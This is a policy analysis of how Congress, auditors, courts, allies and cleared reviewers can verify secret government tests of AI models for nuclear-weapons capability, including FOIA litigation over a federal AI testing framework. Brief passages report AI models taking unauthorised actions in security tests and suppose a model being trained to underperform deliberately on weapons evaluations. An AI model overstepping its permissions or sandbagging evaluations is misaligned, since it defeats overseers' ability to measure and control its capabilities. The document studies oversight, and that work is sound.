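Nuclear weapons add a further obstacle because two sets of access rules can apply to the evidence. To read Restricted Data, staff need a need to know and a clearance that covers it, usually the Energy Department's own "Q" clearance. But under the U.S. Code, the Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence can jointly remove intelligence about other countries' nuclear programs from that category so that intelligence agencies can use it under their own rules. A staff member could therefore have access to the NNSA's test questions but not to the estimate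 of what a foreign program already knows, or the reverse, and working out the uplift requires both.

Members of Congress who find a public rule-out misleading face limits on saying so. House members must swear not to disclose classified information except as the House authorises. Senators take no such oath, but Senate rules still bind them. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in Congress, which allowed Senator Mike Gravel to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record in 1971. A chamber can still punish a member who discloses classified information, and the executive branch may become less willing to share it. A senator might take those risks to inform the public about a war, but probably not to reveal that a system card left out a caveat.

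### Oversight by letter

Much of what Congress has done about secret AI testing in 2026 has been to write letters. In a June 26 letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House about reports that it had told CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. He supported the NSA's larger role but wanted CAISI's research published where possible, noting that the center's public reports had exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

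Five Democratic senators sent another U.S. Senate (2026) letter on August 3, asking six senior officials who evaluates models, by what standards, and whether independent experts can take part in the benchmarking. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. One of the five was Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee. Few members of Congress have better access to secrets, yet he was asking for basic facts about the procedure.

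Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Anthropic on August 10 about three incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions during security tests. In a second letter on September 2, Casar (2026) called the company's reply "insufficient", saying that it had withheld the logs and had not fully answered most of his questions. For example, Anthropic had not explained which models and dates its review of 141,006 test runs covered. Casar also objected to the company's assurance that the safeguards on its commercial models would have prevented the incidents, calling it "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate". He demanded full answers by September 15.

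These incidents involved hacking, so weapons secrecy did not stop Anthropic from releasing the logs. Casar's letter had no legal force because it came from a single representative. A committee can issue a subpoena, but only if its majority or its chair wants one. For a nuclear test, a subpoena to the developer would produce little because the NNSA gave Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance. Congress would have to ask the NNSA for the underlying evidence.

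### Auditors who can look on Congress's behalf

Congress can also turn to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), its investigative arm, which has auditors with clearances and already audits the NNSA's warhead work. A committee could ask the GAO to check whether the NNSA's tests bring out a model's full ability and use positive controls, and whether its summaries to developers include the testers' doubts.

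Intelligence agencies have been less cooperative with the GAO. In the late 1970s it investigated whether someone had diverted weapons-grade uranium missing from a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. The FBI and the CIA refused to share their files, and the GAO could not force them to. *Intelligence Agencies Are Told to Cooperate with GAO* (Aftergood, 2011) reports that in 2011 the Director of National Intelligence ordered the agencies to cooperate with the GAO "to the fullest extent possible". According to FAS's *DoD Should Not “Categorically” Deny GAO Access to Intelligence*, the Pentagon told its own intelligence agencies not to refuse requests "categorically", but conceded that the GAO might be unable to compel access. The GAO would therefore find it easier to audit the NNSA's questions and answers than the intelligence about what a foreign program knows.

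The GAO cannot publish what an agency has classified, but it publishes the titles of its restricted reports. GAO's *Restricted Reports* lists one on protecting nuclear material overseas from theft and sabotage. The public could learn the same way that an audit of the NNSA's AI tests existed, and members of Congress could request a copy. FAS (2015) noted that the list leaves out classified titles and reports that focus on a single intelligence agency, so an audit of the NSA's secret hacking benchmark might never appear on it.

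### State legislators have no route

State legislatures have written much of the American law on advanced AI. California's SB 53 counts expert-level help with nuclear weapons among the catastrophic risks that large developers must address. But holding office does not entitle a state legislator to see classified information. A 2010 executive order lets federal agencies grant security clearances to state and local officials who need access. It makes special provision for governors but not for legislators.

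In 2026 California's legislature was considering SB 813, a bill to create a commission that would designate private organisations to verify the safety of AI models. Participation would be voluntary, as it is in the federal framework for reviewing new models that officials completed in August under Executive Order 14409. Josh Becker, a state senator whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, told a federal court that legislators had to decide whether to copy, complement or depart from the federal framework, but none of them was allowed to read it (Becker, 2026, *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker*).

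Becker also reported a threat that federal law would override whatever California decided. The US Senate had voted 99 to 1 in 2025 against a moratorium on state AI laws, yet federal officials reportedly argued that those laws might be invalid. The Justice Department had also joined a lawsuit against another state's AI statute. Constituents were asking whether the government might repeat its June order, which had led Anthropic to cut off its two most advanced models worldwide at about 90 minutes' notice. Becker could not tell them what criteria the government used.

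His complaint concerned a procedure, which the government could have shown him without handing over test questions. If California legislators wanted to write a law that depended on the NNSA's nuclear findings, they would have even less evidence to work with. They could require a developer to disclose what it knows, but the developer knows little, and a state cannot order a federal agency to open its classified files.

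### What judges can see

Federal judges, like members of Congress, need no security clearance. When someone sues under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the judge can examine the disputed records in private and order their release. But in national security cases, judges usually defer to officials' sworn descriptions of the harm that disclosure would cause.

*United States v. Reynolds* (1953) shows the danger of courts deferring too much to the government. In 1948 a B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians killed on board sued. The Air Force refused to show the accident report even to the trial judge, saying that this would endanger national security. The Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. In 2000 a daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report, which described poor maintenance and contained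 little about the secret equipment. A federal appeals court still refused in 2005 to reopen the case, accepting that details of the aircraft might have been sensitive at the time.

Nobody appears to have sued to obtain the NNSA's tests of Claude. The closest case concerns the framework that Becker wanted to read, which covers AI models' hacking ability. The plaintiff did not ask for the classified part, so the case is a useful test of how much an outsider can learn about the procedure around a secret evaluation.

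### The suit over the testing framework

On August 3, 2026, an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework was finished but declined to describe it. The official acknowledged that it was unclassified but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". A day later, leading AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia agreed to the framework at a White House meeting, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The public did not learn which models it covered or which organisations, called "trusted partners", would get new models early.

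Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent FOIA requests to four agencies on August 7. It asked for the framework's text, its legal basis, the names of the participants, and information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies share information about software flaws. The group also requested expedited processing, which agencies must grant or deny within ten days. Only the Office of the National Cyber Director addressed the substance of the requests, and it said it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources.

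Protect Democracy sued on September 1 and asked the court to order the agencies to move faster. Its *Complaint* (2026) requests the "unclassified procedural and contractual architecture" around the classified benchmarks and thresholds, but not the benchmarks or thresholds themselves. It argues that Congress cannot oversee a program without seeing its terms and that courts cannot review action they cannot identify. The group's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) argues that delay would defeat the request because new models were already going through the review.

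Ordinary FOIA requests move slowly. The government's backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, when people filed 1.7 million requests, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier*. A simple request to the Education Department took an average of 171 days.

Journalists had a related complaint. Justin Hendrix, editor of the news site Tech Policy Press, told the court in *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (2026) that his publication had covered classified programs before, but never an unclassified set of rules whose details only a few private companies knew. He said reporters could not check officials' statements against the text or tell readers which companies were taking part. According to an article he cited, even the people who built a model might not learn its score if they lacked clearances.

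In September the two sides reached an agreement, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record. Semafor reported that more than two dozen groups from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the other signatories warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government.

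The government answered on Friday, October 30, twelve weeks after the first request, and withheld everything, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) examined the government's letter and the attached index, which together covered 30 records and 60 pages.

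| Withheld record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31, 2026 | 1, 3, 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24, 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI companies who the trusted partners were | 46 | June 25 to September 17, 2026 | 1, 3, 4 |

The index has been legally required since *Vaughn v. Rosen*, a 1973 appeals court decision. Before then, an agency could claim that a large batch of documents was exempt, and the requester could not contest individual ones. A Vaughn index lists each record with the reason for withholding it, so that the requester can dispute the reasons and the judge can rule on them. Protect Democracy (2026) had asked for one in its original requests. The index gave outsiders the framework's title, date and length. It also showed that officials had discussed their legal authority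 with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It listed no record of the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE.

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information, and the government wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That phrase falls between the standard definitions of Secret ("serious damage") and Top Secret ("exceptionally grave damage"). The claim is also hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been wrong, or only parts of the text may be classified. The government may also have classified the framework later, which the rules allow after a FOIA request if a senior official directs it for that particular document.

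Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects. The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which keeps confidential the hacking warnings that companies give the government. That law may be a better basis for withholding some of the messages about trusted partners than a framework that officials wrote themselves.

The government invoked Exemption 4, for confidential business information, because it had derived the list of partners from AI companies' customer lists. Exemption 5 protects privileged material inside the government, including legal advice, discussions before a decision and communications with the president. The protection for discussions normally ends when officials adopt a final policy, but the protection for presidential communications does not. The D.C. Circuit (2025), which hears appeals from the judge's court in this case, applied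 the presidential communications privilege to plans on voting that agencies had prepared for the White House. It noted that this privilege covers whole documents, even final ones.

Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also filed a FOIA request. He told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that the cyber director's office and the agencies carrying out the framework have no executive privilege. Protect Democracy could also argue that officials had already shared the framework's terms with companies, which weakens any claim that they were confidential advice to the president. But sharing a document with selected companies does not automatically defeat Exemption 1.

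The law also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The government claimed it could not separate anything, not even a sentence describing how a company applies. A judge could test that claim in an afternoon by reading all seven pages. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the exemptions in the documents it had reviewed by November 6.

A request for the NNSA's nuclear tests would probably fail more completely. Courts treat the Atomic Energy Act as a law that qualifies under Exemption 3, so the government could withhold test questions and answers as Restricted Data without showing that an official had classified each one. The number of testers, the time they spent and the controls they caught are not obviously Restricted Data, so a requester who asked only for those would have a stronger case. An index might at least reveal which Claude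 models the agency had tested.

### The government's case for secrecy

Officials told reporters that the framework had to stay private for national security reasons and because it was still changing. The second reason is weak, because Anthropic has published several versions of its scaling policy in two years, with a log of changes, and outsiders can see which version was in force when it released a model.

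The better argument is that developers would learn from a published threshold how to stay just below it. This has happened with computer chips. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips that could exchange data above a certain speed. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with connections slow enough to stay under the limit. The government rewrote the rule a year later. A developer that knew the questions and pass mark in a weapons test could likewise train a model to answer just enough of them wrong, without making it less useful to a weapons program. A foreign government would also learn from the threshold how much help it could expect from a model that had passed.

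These concerns justify hiding the questions and a numerical pass mark, but they apply much less to a threshold stated in words. Anthropic has said publicly that a model must not "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, which gives nobody a number to stay just below. Officials have shown the framework to the companies best able to tune their models to evade it, so keeping it from Becker does not prevent that kind of evasion.

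There is a stronger justification for keeping the trusted partners' names secret, because hackers might target organisations that have early access to a powerful model. Officials could still publish the criteria for choosing them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, another think tank, accepted in The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". It would also make sense for a nuclear rule-out to keep its tests classified and publish how the process works.

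### What Britain can see and other allies cannot

Britain has the best legal route of any foreign government to American nuclear evidence. After the Second World War, the United States stopped sharing nearly all nuclear weapons information, even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the first bombs. Congress relaxed the law in 1958 to let the president share weapon design data with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing nuclear weapons, provided that sharing would improve the ally's weapons and would not create an unreasonable security risk. Britain, which had by then tested a hydrogen bomb, signed the Mutual Defence Agreement with the United States that July. The two governments have exchanged designs, materials and test data under it ever since, and in 2024 they removed the requirement to renew parts of it every ten years.

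British warhead scientists could therefore be well suited to check the NNSA's work on an AI model. They know which answers are correct, and their government does not depend on the developer or the NNSA for its budget. Neither the British nor the American government has said publicly whether they exchange AI test questions or results under the agreement. Even if they do, Britain needs American consent to pass American data to a third country. Without it, a British minister could tell the German or Japanese government that the result looked sound but could not show them the data behind it.

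Allies without nuclear weapons cannot qualify under the 1958 change. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids the United States to help them make such weapons, and a graded list of design questions and correct answers could help them do so. NATO members receive some nuclear data for uses such as planning and training, but not the details of warhead design. Under the U.S. Code's *Safeguards and Security Matters*, the Energy Secretary may let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect a US weapons laboratory only after certifying to Congress that no Restricted Data will be revealed.

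France has nuclear weapons but no agreement with the United States as broad as Britain's. In 1989 the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed that American officials had got around the restrictions in the 1970s. French scientists described their plans, and the Americans indicated whether they were on the wrong track, a practice known as "negative guidance". A similar practice might help an ally to test an AI model. The ally would write its own questions, and the NNSA would warn it off poor ones. But each warning reveals a little about weapon design, so the method is limited to countries that already know a great deal about it.

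### What the European Union can demand

The European Union has legal power over companies that sell AI models in Europe, although it has no nuclear secrets to trade. Under its AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and answer questions. It can also test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can request access through the developer's software interface or to the source code. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks to assess. The code commits them to send the AI Office a report on each of their most advanced models.

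For biology, these powers could get the AI Office more evidence than any member of Congress has obtained by letter. The Office could ask Anthropic for the red teamers' scores, the instructions they received and the reasons for the final judgment on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic controls much of this material and could send it in confidence. European officials must protect trade secrets they receive this way.

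For nuclear weapons, the office could demand that Anthropic hand over what the NNSA told the company, but it has no authority over the NNSA itself. If any Anthropic employees with clearances have seen Restricted Data, American criminal law forbids them to send it to Brussels, and a European fine would not change that. The office could still learn from Anthropic which models the NNSA tested, when, for how long and with which safeguards off, unless the US government has classified those facts too.

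The office might instead run its own test of AI models' nuclear weapons knowledge. France is the only EU member with the knowledge to write and grade a test like the NNSA's, and the EU treaties let a member state withhold information if it believes disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The office would probably end up with an unclassified test like the one OpenAI published for deep research in 2025, with the same gap that OpenAI acknowledged.

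### What China could accept

China has its own warhead designers, so it does not need the NNSA's answers to test American models. Its scientists could test any model they could access with questions drawn from their own secrets. They would not normally have the version without safeguards, which is the one that matters for a rule-out, unless anyone can download the model's weights. CAISI has already used downloadable weights to test DeepSeek's models and published the results. Both governments can therefore learn something about each other's models without exchanging evidence, although neither could easily publish what it found about nuclear weapons.

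The agreements on AI that the United States and China reached in late 2026 do not involve shared evidence. In September the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump spoke of joint guardrails without giving details, and China, in its account, called for AI to remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this.

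Each side can make a promise like that without opening a laboratory or revealing what its testers know. China could probably accept similar measures, such as a notice when either side finds that a model gives serious help with weapons, a description of how each government tests, or joint exercises on unclassified problems. It has little reason to believe an American announcement that an American model is safe, since the US government would want to keep a real military advantage secret. Beijing could give more weight to an American warning about an American model, because Washington would be admitting a problem with an American product.

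## Can outside reviewers with security clearances vouch for the result?

A cleared reviewer is someone outside the developer and the testing agency who has the security clearance to read the classified tests and tells everyone else whether the rule-out is sound. Congress took this approach with the plutonium in US warheads when it required the NNSA to bring in an independent panel, and it could do the same for tests of AI models.

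How much a review by cleared outsiders proves depends on who chose the reviewers, what they saw, what they may publish and who can overrule them. The public still cannot read the evidence, so it has to trust that the reviewers were competent and saw everything that mattered, and that nobody altered their verdict before it was published.

Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much a cleared reviewer's endorsement helps. Suppose an outsider thinks the agency's test is equally likely to be good, catching 90 percent of dangerous models, or weak, catching 30 percent. With full reporting and a prior of 20 percent, a rule-out leaves a 9 percent chance of uplift above the threshold. Suppose also that a reviewer would endorse 90 percent of good tests and 30 percent of weak ones. If the reviewer endorses this test, the chance falls to 6 percent, but if the agency can rewrite half of all unfavourable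 reviews into endorsements, it falls only to 8 percent. Blocking unfavourable reviews weakens the published endorsements less than rewriting them does, but the public may be unable to tell a blocked review from one that never took place.

### Research centres as assessors of a classified test

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Mingyan Liu, October 9, 2026) proposes outside assessors for the secret hacking benchmark under Executive Order 14409. On Liu's reading of the order, the NSA director both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that one agency should not do both, because then no outside expert can catch its errors. For example, if the benchmark left out one kind of attack, the NSA would clear a model that was very good at that attack and would have no reason to look again.

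Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. Universities or nonprofits run these centers under long-term government contracts. Liu's candidates are MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already work on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies concerned. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess.

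Liu models the proposal on FedRAMP, the program through which the government approves cloud services after an outside assessor examines them. Federal agencies with clearances would still make the final decision, so an outsider would also need to know whether they had followed the assessor's advice.

Liu admits that an extra assessor would take time and money, but considers the cost manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Time may be the bigger problem, because the assessor would have to fit its work into the order's 30-day limit on early government access or persuade developers to extend it.

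The proposal does more to keep the assessors independent of developers than of the government. All four centers work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and the Institute for Defense Analyses runs its computing center for the NSA.

A nuclear version would have the same difficulty. The nuclear weapons laboratories know most about warheads, but the NNSA funds them, so they would be checking their own sponsor's work, perhaps alongside colleagues who had helped write the test. But Los Alamos and Livermore have long reviewed each other's warhead work, and their rivalry gives each a motive to find the other's mistakes. If one laboratory wrote the NNSA's questions, the other could review them.

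### Do the proposed audit levels fit classified evidence?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels" for how much confidence an audit of an AI company deserves. The auditors would be private organisations with secure access to confidential information.

| Level | What the auditor can rely on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
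| 1 | Mostly information from the company, about particular systems | The best of current practice, recommended for all frontier developers |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions, and a wider range of systems and internal processes | Not yet feasible |
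| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

To reach the highest level, an auditor must be able to rule out deception, such as a company showing the auditor a weaker model or leaving out a bad result, rather than merely find no sign of it. Brundage and colleagues call for research and trial audits to make this feasible.

Classified evidence does not fit neatly into any level of the scale, because the scale measures how far an auditor depends on the company, and the company does not hold the evidence. An auditor could verify every file at Anthropic and still have to rely on the NNSA's word for the nuclear result. To apply the scale in full, the auditor would also have to examine the NNSA, which would require a clearance and the agency's consent.

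Even so, the scale would be useful for the evidence the developer holds. An auditor without a clearance could check that Anthropic gave the NNSA its strongest version of a model, with the safeguards off. The public could then treat the finding as having, for example, level 2 assurance for the developer's part and no independent assurance for the agency's part.

Some of the recommended safeguards also suit a classified review. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and industry. They also want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings stop being valid, because a change to a model can make an accurate audit misleading within days. A cleared reviewer could publish all of this without revealing classified information. They also suggest that companies show full audits to their boards, but this would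 be harder with nuclear findings because directors would need clearances too.

### What Anthropic's policy promises reviewers

Anthropic's current scaling policy, version 3.4, contains the most detailed public rules any developer has accepted for outside review of a risk report. Anthropic calls such reviews an experiment. It commits to choosing reviewers who have experience testing for dangerous abilities, especially with how such tests can mislead, and who have reasons to be candid. For example, it says reviewers should not be teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

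A reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Nor may the individual reviewers or anyone above them in the organisation's chain of command, and these people also must not have close personal ties to anyone at the company. Anthropic picks the reviewers, but it must consult its board and get approval from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders who have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors.

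Anthropic must send the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Reviewers judge the reasoning, say where they disagree and recommend ways to reduce risk. They also judge the redactions, including whether the hidden passages matter to any disagreement they have with the company. Under the policy, they must keep confidential information secret, such as national security matters, but otherwise "will not be restricted in what they can publish".

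The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate, but the board and the Trust must also approve the report when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks. A critical review cannot stop a release, though it can embarrass the company.

Outside reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or to protect its legal rights. A reviewer without a clearance therefore can't see classified tests any more than the public can. A clearance alone would not be enough, because access also requires a need to know, which the NNSA decides. In practice, the NNSA would have to agree to Anthropic's choice of reviewer and then show that person material it had not shown Anthropic.

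Anthropic's policy requires it to commission an outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Crossing a weapons threshold does not trigger this requirement. The policy's thresholds also no longer mention nuclear weapons, so a reviewer could examine a complete report that contained no nuclear finding.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust could fill part of the gap. Since April 29, 2026, it has been able to make Anthropic commission a public or private review of all or part of a risk report. The Next Web and Mowshowitz both said it had not used that power when Anthropic published its second report in August. Mowshowitz thought the Trust should at least do so next time.

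Anthropic published a review by one of its own models, Mythos 5, with the August report. The company gave a copy of the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything. The review took 24 minutes and found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". The Next Web reported that Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair. The reviewer had very broad access but was not independent, since Anthropic had trained it. The review also could not cover classified tests whose details the company did not have.

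### How METR's reviews worked

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments. None of the reviews concerned weapons, but they show what a reviewer can do when the secrets belong to a cooperative company.

The METR (2025) pilot review covered an earlier report on the risk that a model might sabotage Anthropic's own work. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR commented on the choice of redactions. METR had to accept many of the company's answers in good faith, and it thought its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

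In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It read five passages omitted from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and obtained written answers to more than two dozen questions. It then used this material in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In that section of its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

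The lowest answer on the survey form was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. METR pointed out that employees who gave this answer might have put the chance anywhere from zero to almost 50 percent. Five of the 16 had first given a different answer, and Anthropic had gone back to them to clarify. The survey's title and wording also made it plain that the purpose was to rule out a dangerous level of ability.

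Anthropic reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from private correspondence that one of them had never directly answered the question. A reader of the public report could not have discovered this. A similar mistake could easily occur in a classified weapons test, for example if a summary counted a specialist who had not finished the exercise as having found no uplift.

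On April 27, METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review. One judged the report as it stood, and the other accounted for corrections Anthropic was expected to make. The updated version dropped a significant objection about the missing answer and a minor one about the word "modest", which Anthropic had used in the survey but not in the report. The other objections remained, and METR told readers to refer to the original.

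In both versions, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to show this. With only that evidence, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. A cleared reviewer of a nuclear rule-out could not rely on such public experience, since a state that had received significant help would hide it.

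METR did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. It noted that Anthropic treats automated AI research as an early warning for dangerous research in other fields. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, and said it lacked the weapons expertise to investigate the claim deeply.

Anthropic could remove sensitive passages from the review or veto its publication, but did neither. METR could disclose that a redaction had been made, and could say throughout that a review was under way. These two rights limited the damage a veto could do, because outsiders would have noticed if the promised review never appeared. METR wants future agreements to drop the general veto and allow only redactions. A nuclear agency could grant reviewers the same two rights without disclosing anything about weapons.

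METR's review took 52 days from the first documents to the final versions, while Anthropic's policy requests 30. By then Anthropic had announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR had to state that its review did not apply to the new model.

### Examiners who stay inside the company

Some proposals would avoid such delays by placing reviewers inside AI companies while the companies build their models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. These inspectors see the daily work instead of a report prepared for them, and can ask about a problem on the day it happens.

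*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing a team of federal examiners inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to their facilities and models. The examiners would test whether each model's safeguards matched its risk, but would have no say over content moderation or business decisions.

The paper also proposes that federal agencies and the Energy Department's national laboratories draw up a public scale of AI hazards within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A company that knowingly concealed serious risks in AI for high-risk military or intelligence work could face civil penalties. The paper reads like a legislator's policy platform, but it names no author, office or committee. Its origin is therefore unclear, and it should not be treated as a bill before Congress.

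The ATOMIC Act, a bipartisan 2026 bill from Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, would have national laboratory researchers test the largest AI models for nuclear-related risks and develop ways to reduce them, according to Deseret News (2026). Those researchers could have the right clearances, but someone else would still have to review their work because they would be running the tests themselves.

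The FRONTIER Act would require each very large developer to retain a licensed private verifier for continuing assessment, with access to unredacted material. Violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). But a licence to verify a company's safeguards would not by itself entitle anyone to read Restricted Data, and the developer would choose its own examiner from the licensed list.

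Outside review has support within the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for embedding independent evaluators in AI laboratories, as the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* noted.

For a nuclear rule-out, resident examiners would be best placed to check the developer's part. They could confirm which version of a model went to the NNSA and whether the company had withheld useful tools. As federal employees, they could also get clearances and read the agency's questions, which would put them among the few people to see both the developer's evidence and the agency's.

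What the public would learn is less certain. The framework paper promises to publish the hazard scale but not the examiners' findings. Bank supervision, one of the paper's models, keeps most findings confidential. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Federal Reserve examiners had 31 open warnings about its management and controls. Depositors learned this only the following month, when the Fed published a review of its own mistakes.

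### Four weaknesses and some replies

Few people are qualified to review a test of an AI model's nuclear weapons capability, because reviewers must understand both warhead physics and AI testing. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, Khan (2026) observed that the United States does not yet have a body of certified assessors and that experts have not agreed on how to measure weapons capability. Many of the people who understand AI testing best work for AI developers, and rules against financial interests would exclude them from reviewing their employers.

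Weapons scientists with clearances could judge the questions and the marking, while AI specialists without clearances judge the prompting, tools and computing time by watching the agency's staff test the same model on unclassified problems. This would catch many mistakes, but it could miss a model that performs fully on ordinary physics and holds back only on weapons questions, so at least one AI specialist with a clearance would have to watch the real test.

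The government can also withdraw a clearance. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission revoked the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led its scientific advisory committee, after a hearing that focused partly on his opposition to a crash program for the hydrogen bomb. The Energy Department annulled the decision in 2022, long after his death. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had rejected claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Trump also ordered clearances suspended at organisations linked to Krebs, including his employer, the security company SentinelOne. Staff at a reviewing organisation could therefore lose their access because of something a colleague said.

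Courts offer little protection to reviewers who lose their access. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that an appeals board could not review the reasons for refusing one. Congress could instead require the agency to disclose when a reviewer loses access before finishing the work. Outsiders could then take the removal into account, though the review would remain unfinished.

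The reviewer may also need permission to publish. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign a lifelong agreement to submit their writing for approval. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without doing so, and in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from it, although the government had not claimed that the book contained classified information. The officials who vet a review of a weapons test may belong to the agency it criticises, and they could argue in good faith that publishing "this test misses an important problem" would help an adversary.

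The agency and the reviewers could agree on the possible verdicts before the review starts. The agency could clear three sentences for publication, stating that the test is adequate, adequate with reservations, or inadequate. It could not then easily argue that the unfavourable one was too dangerous to print. The reviewers could also secure METR's right to say publicly that officials had cut something. A serious flaw might still justify delaying publication while the agency repaired the test, but the parties could set a deadline for that in advance.

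Finally, reviewers may depend on their sponsors. A research center that embarrasses the agency that funds it risks losing its next contract, even if nobody makes a threat. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its main contract with the JASON advisory panel. The panel survived because the NNSA took over as sponsor, but this made it more dependent on an agency whose work it reviews. Having several sponsors reduces this risk, but they may all belong to the same government.

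Congress could make reviewers less dependent on the agency by choosing them itself and funding several years of their work in advance. It already gives the head of the GAO a single 15-year term and makes removal difficult. Cleared reviewers with a fixed term and budget would be freer to report that a test was weak, though they would still need the agency to give them access to its files.

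## What can a summary statement or redacted report tell the public?

The public learns the result of a secret weapons test from a document cleared for release, no matter who checks the test. In an attestation, the signer states publicly that a test took place and what the testers concluded, but does not include the evidence. A redacted report is the full text with the sensitive passages removed, so readers can follow the argument up to each gap.

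In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping people make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". In August it changed that February rating to "low". If Anthropic had published only ratings, readers could not have told whether the models, the safeguards or the company's judgment had changed.

Anthropic explained the correction in the August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had access and that the setting that switched off the filters also switched off their logs. The February assessment had not considered those platforms. Readers could then ask what else the August assessment had missed, and Anthropic said similar undiscovered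 problems were now more likely.

When an agency tests an AI model for nuclear weapons capabilities, a redacted report might have little text left. An attestation is easier to clear for publication, and the agency can add facts about how it ran the test, since these need not describe a weapon.

A signed attestation is more credible if the signer has something to lose. Since 2002, US law has required chief executives of listed companies to personally certify their companies' accounts, and those who knowingly certify false accounts can go to prison. No comparable law appears to cover officials who sign weapons rule-outs.

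### What an agency could publish

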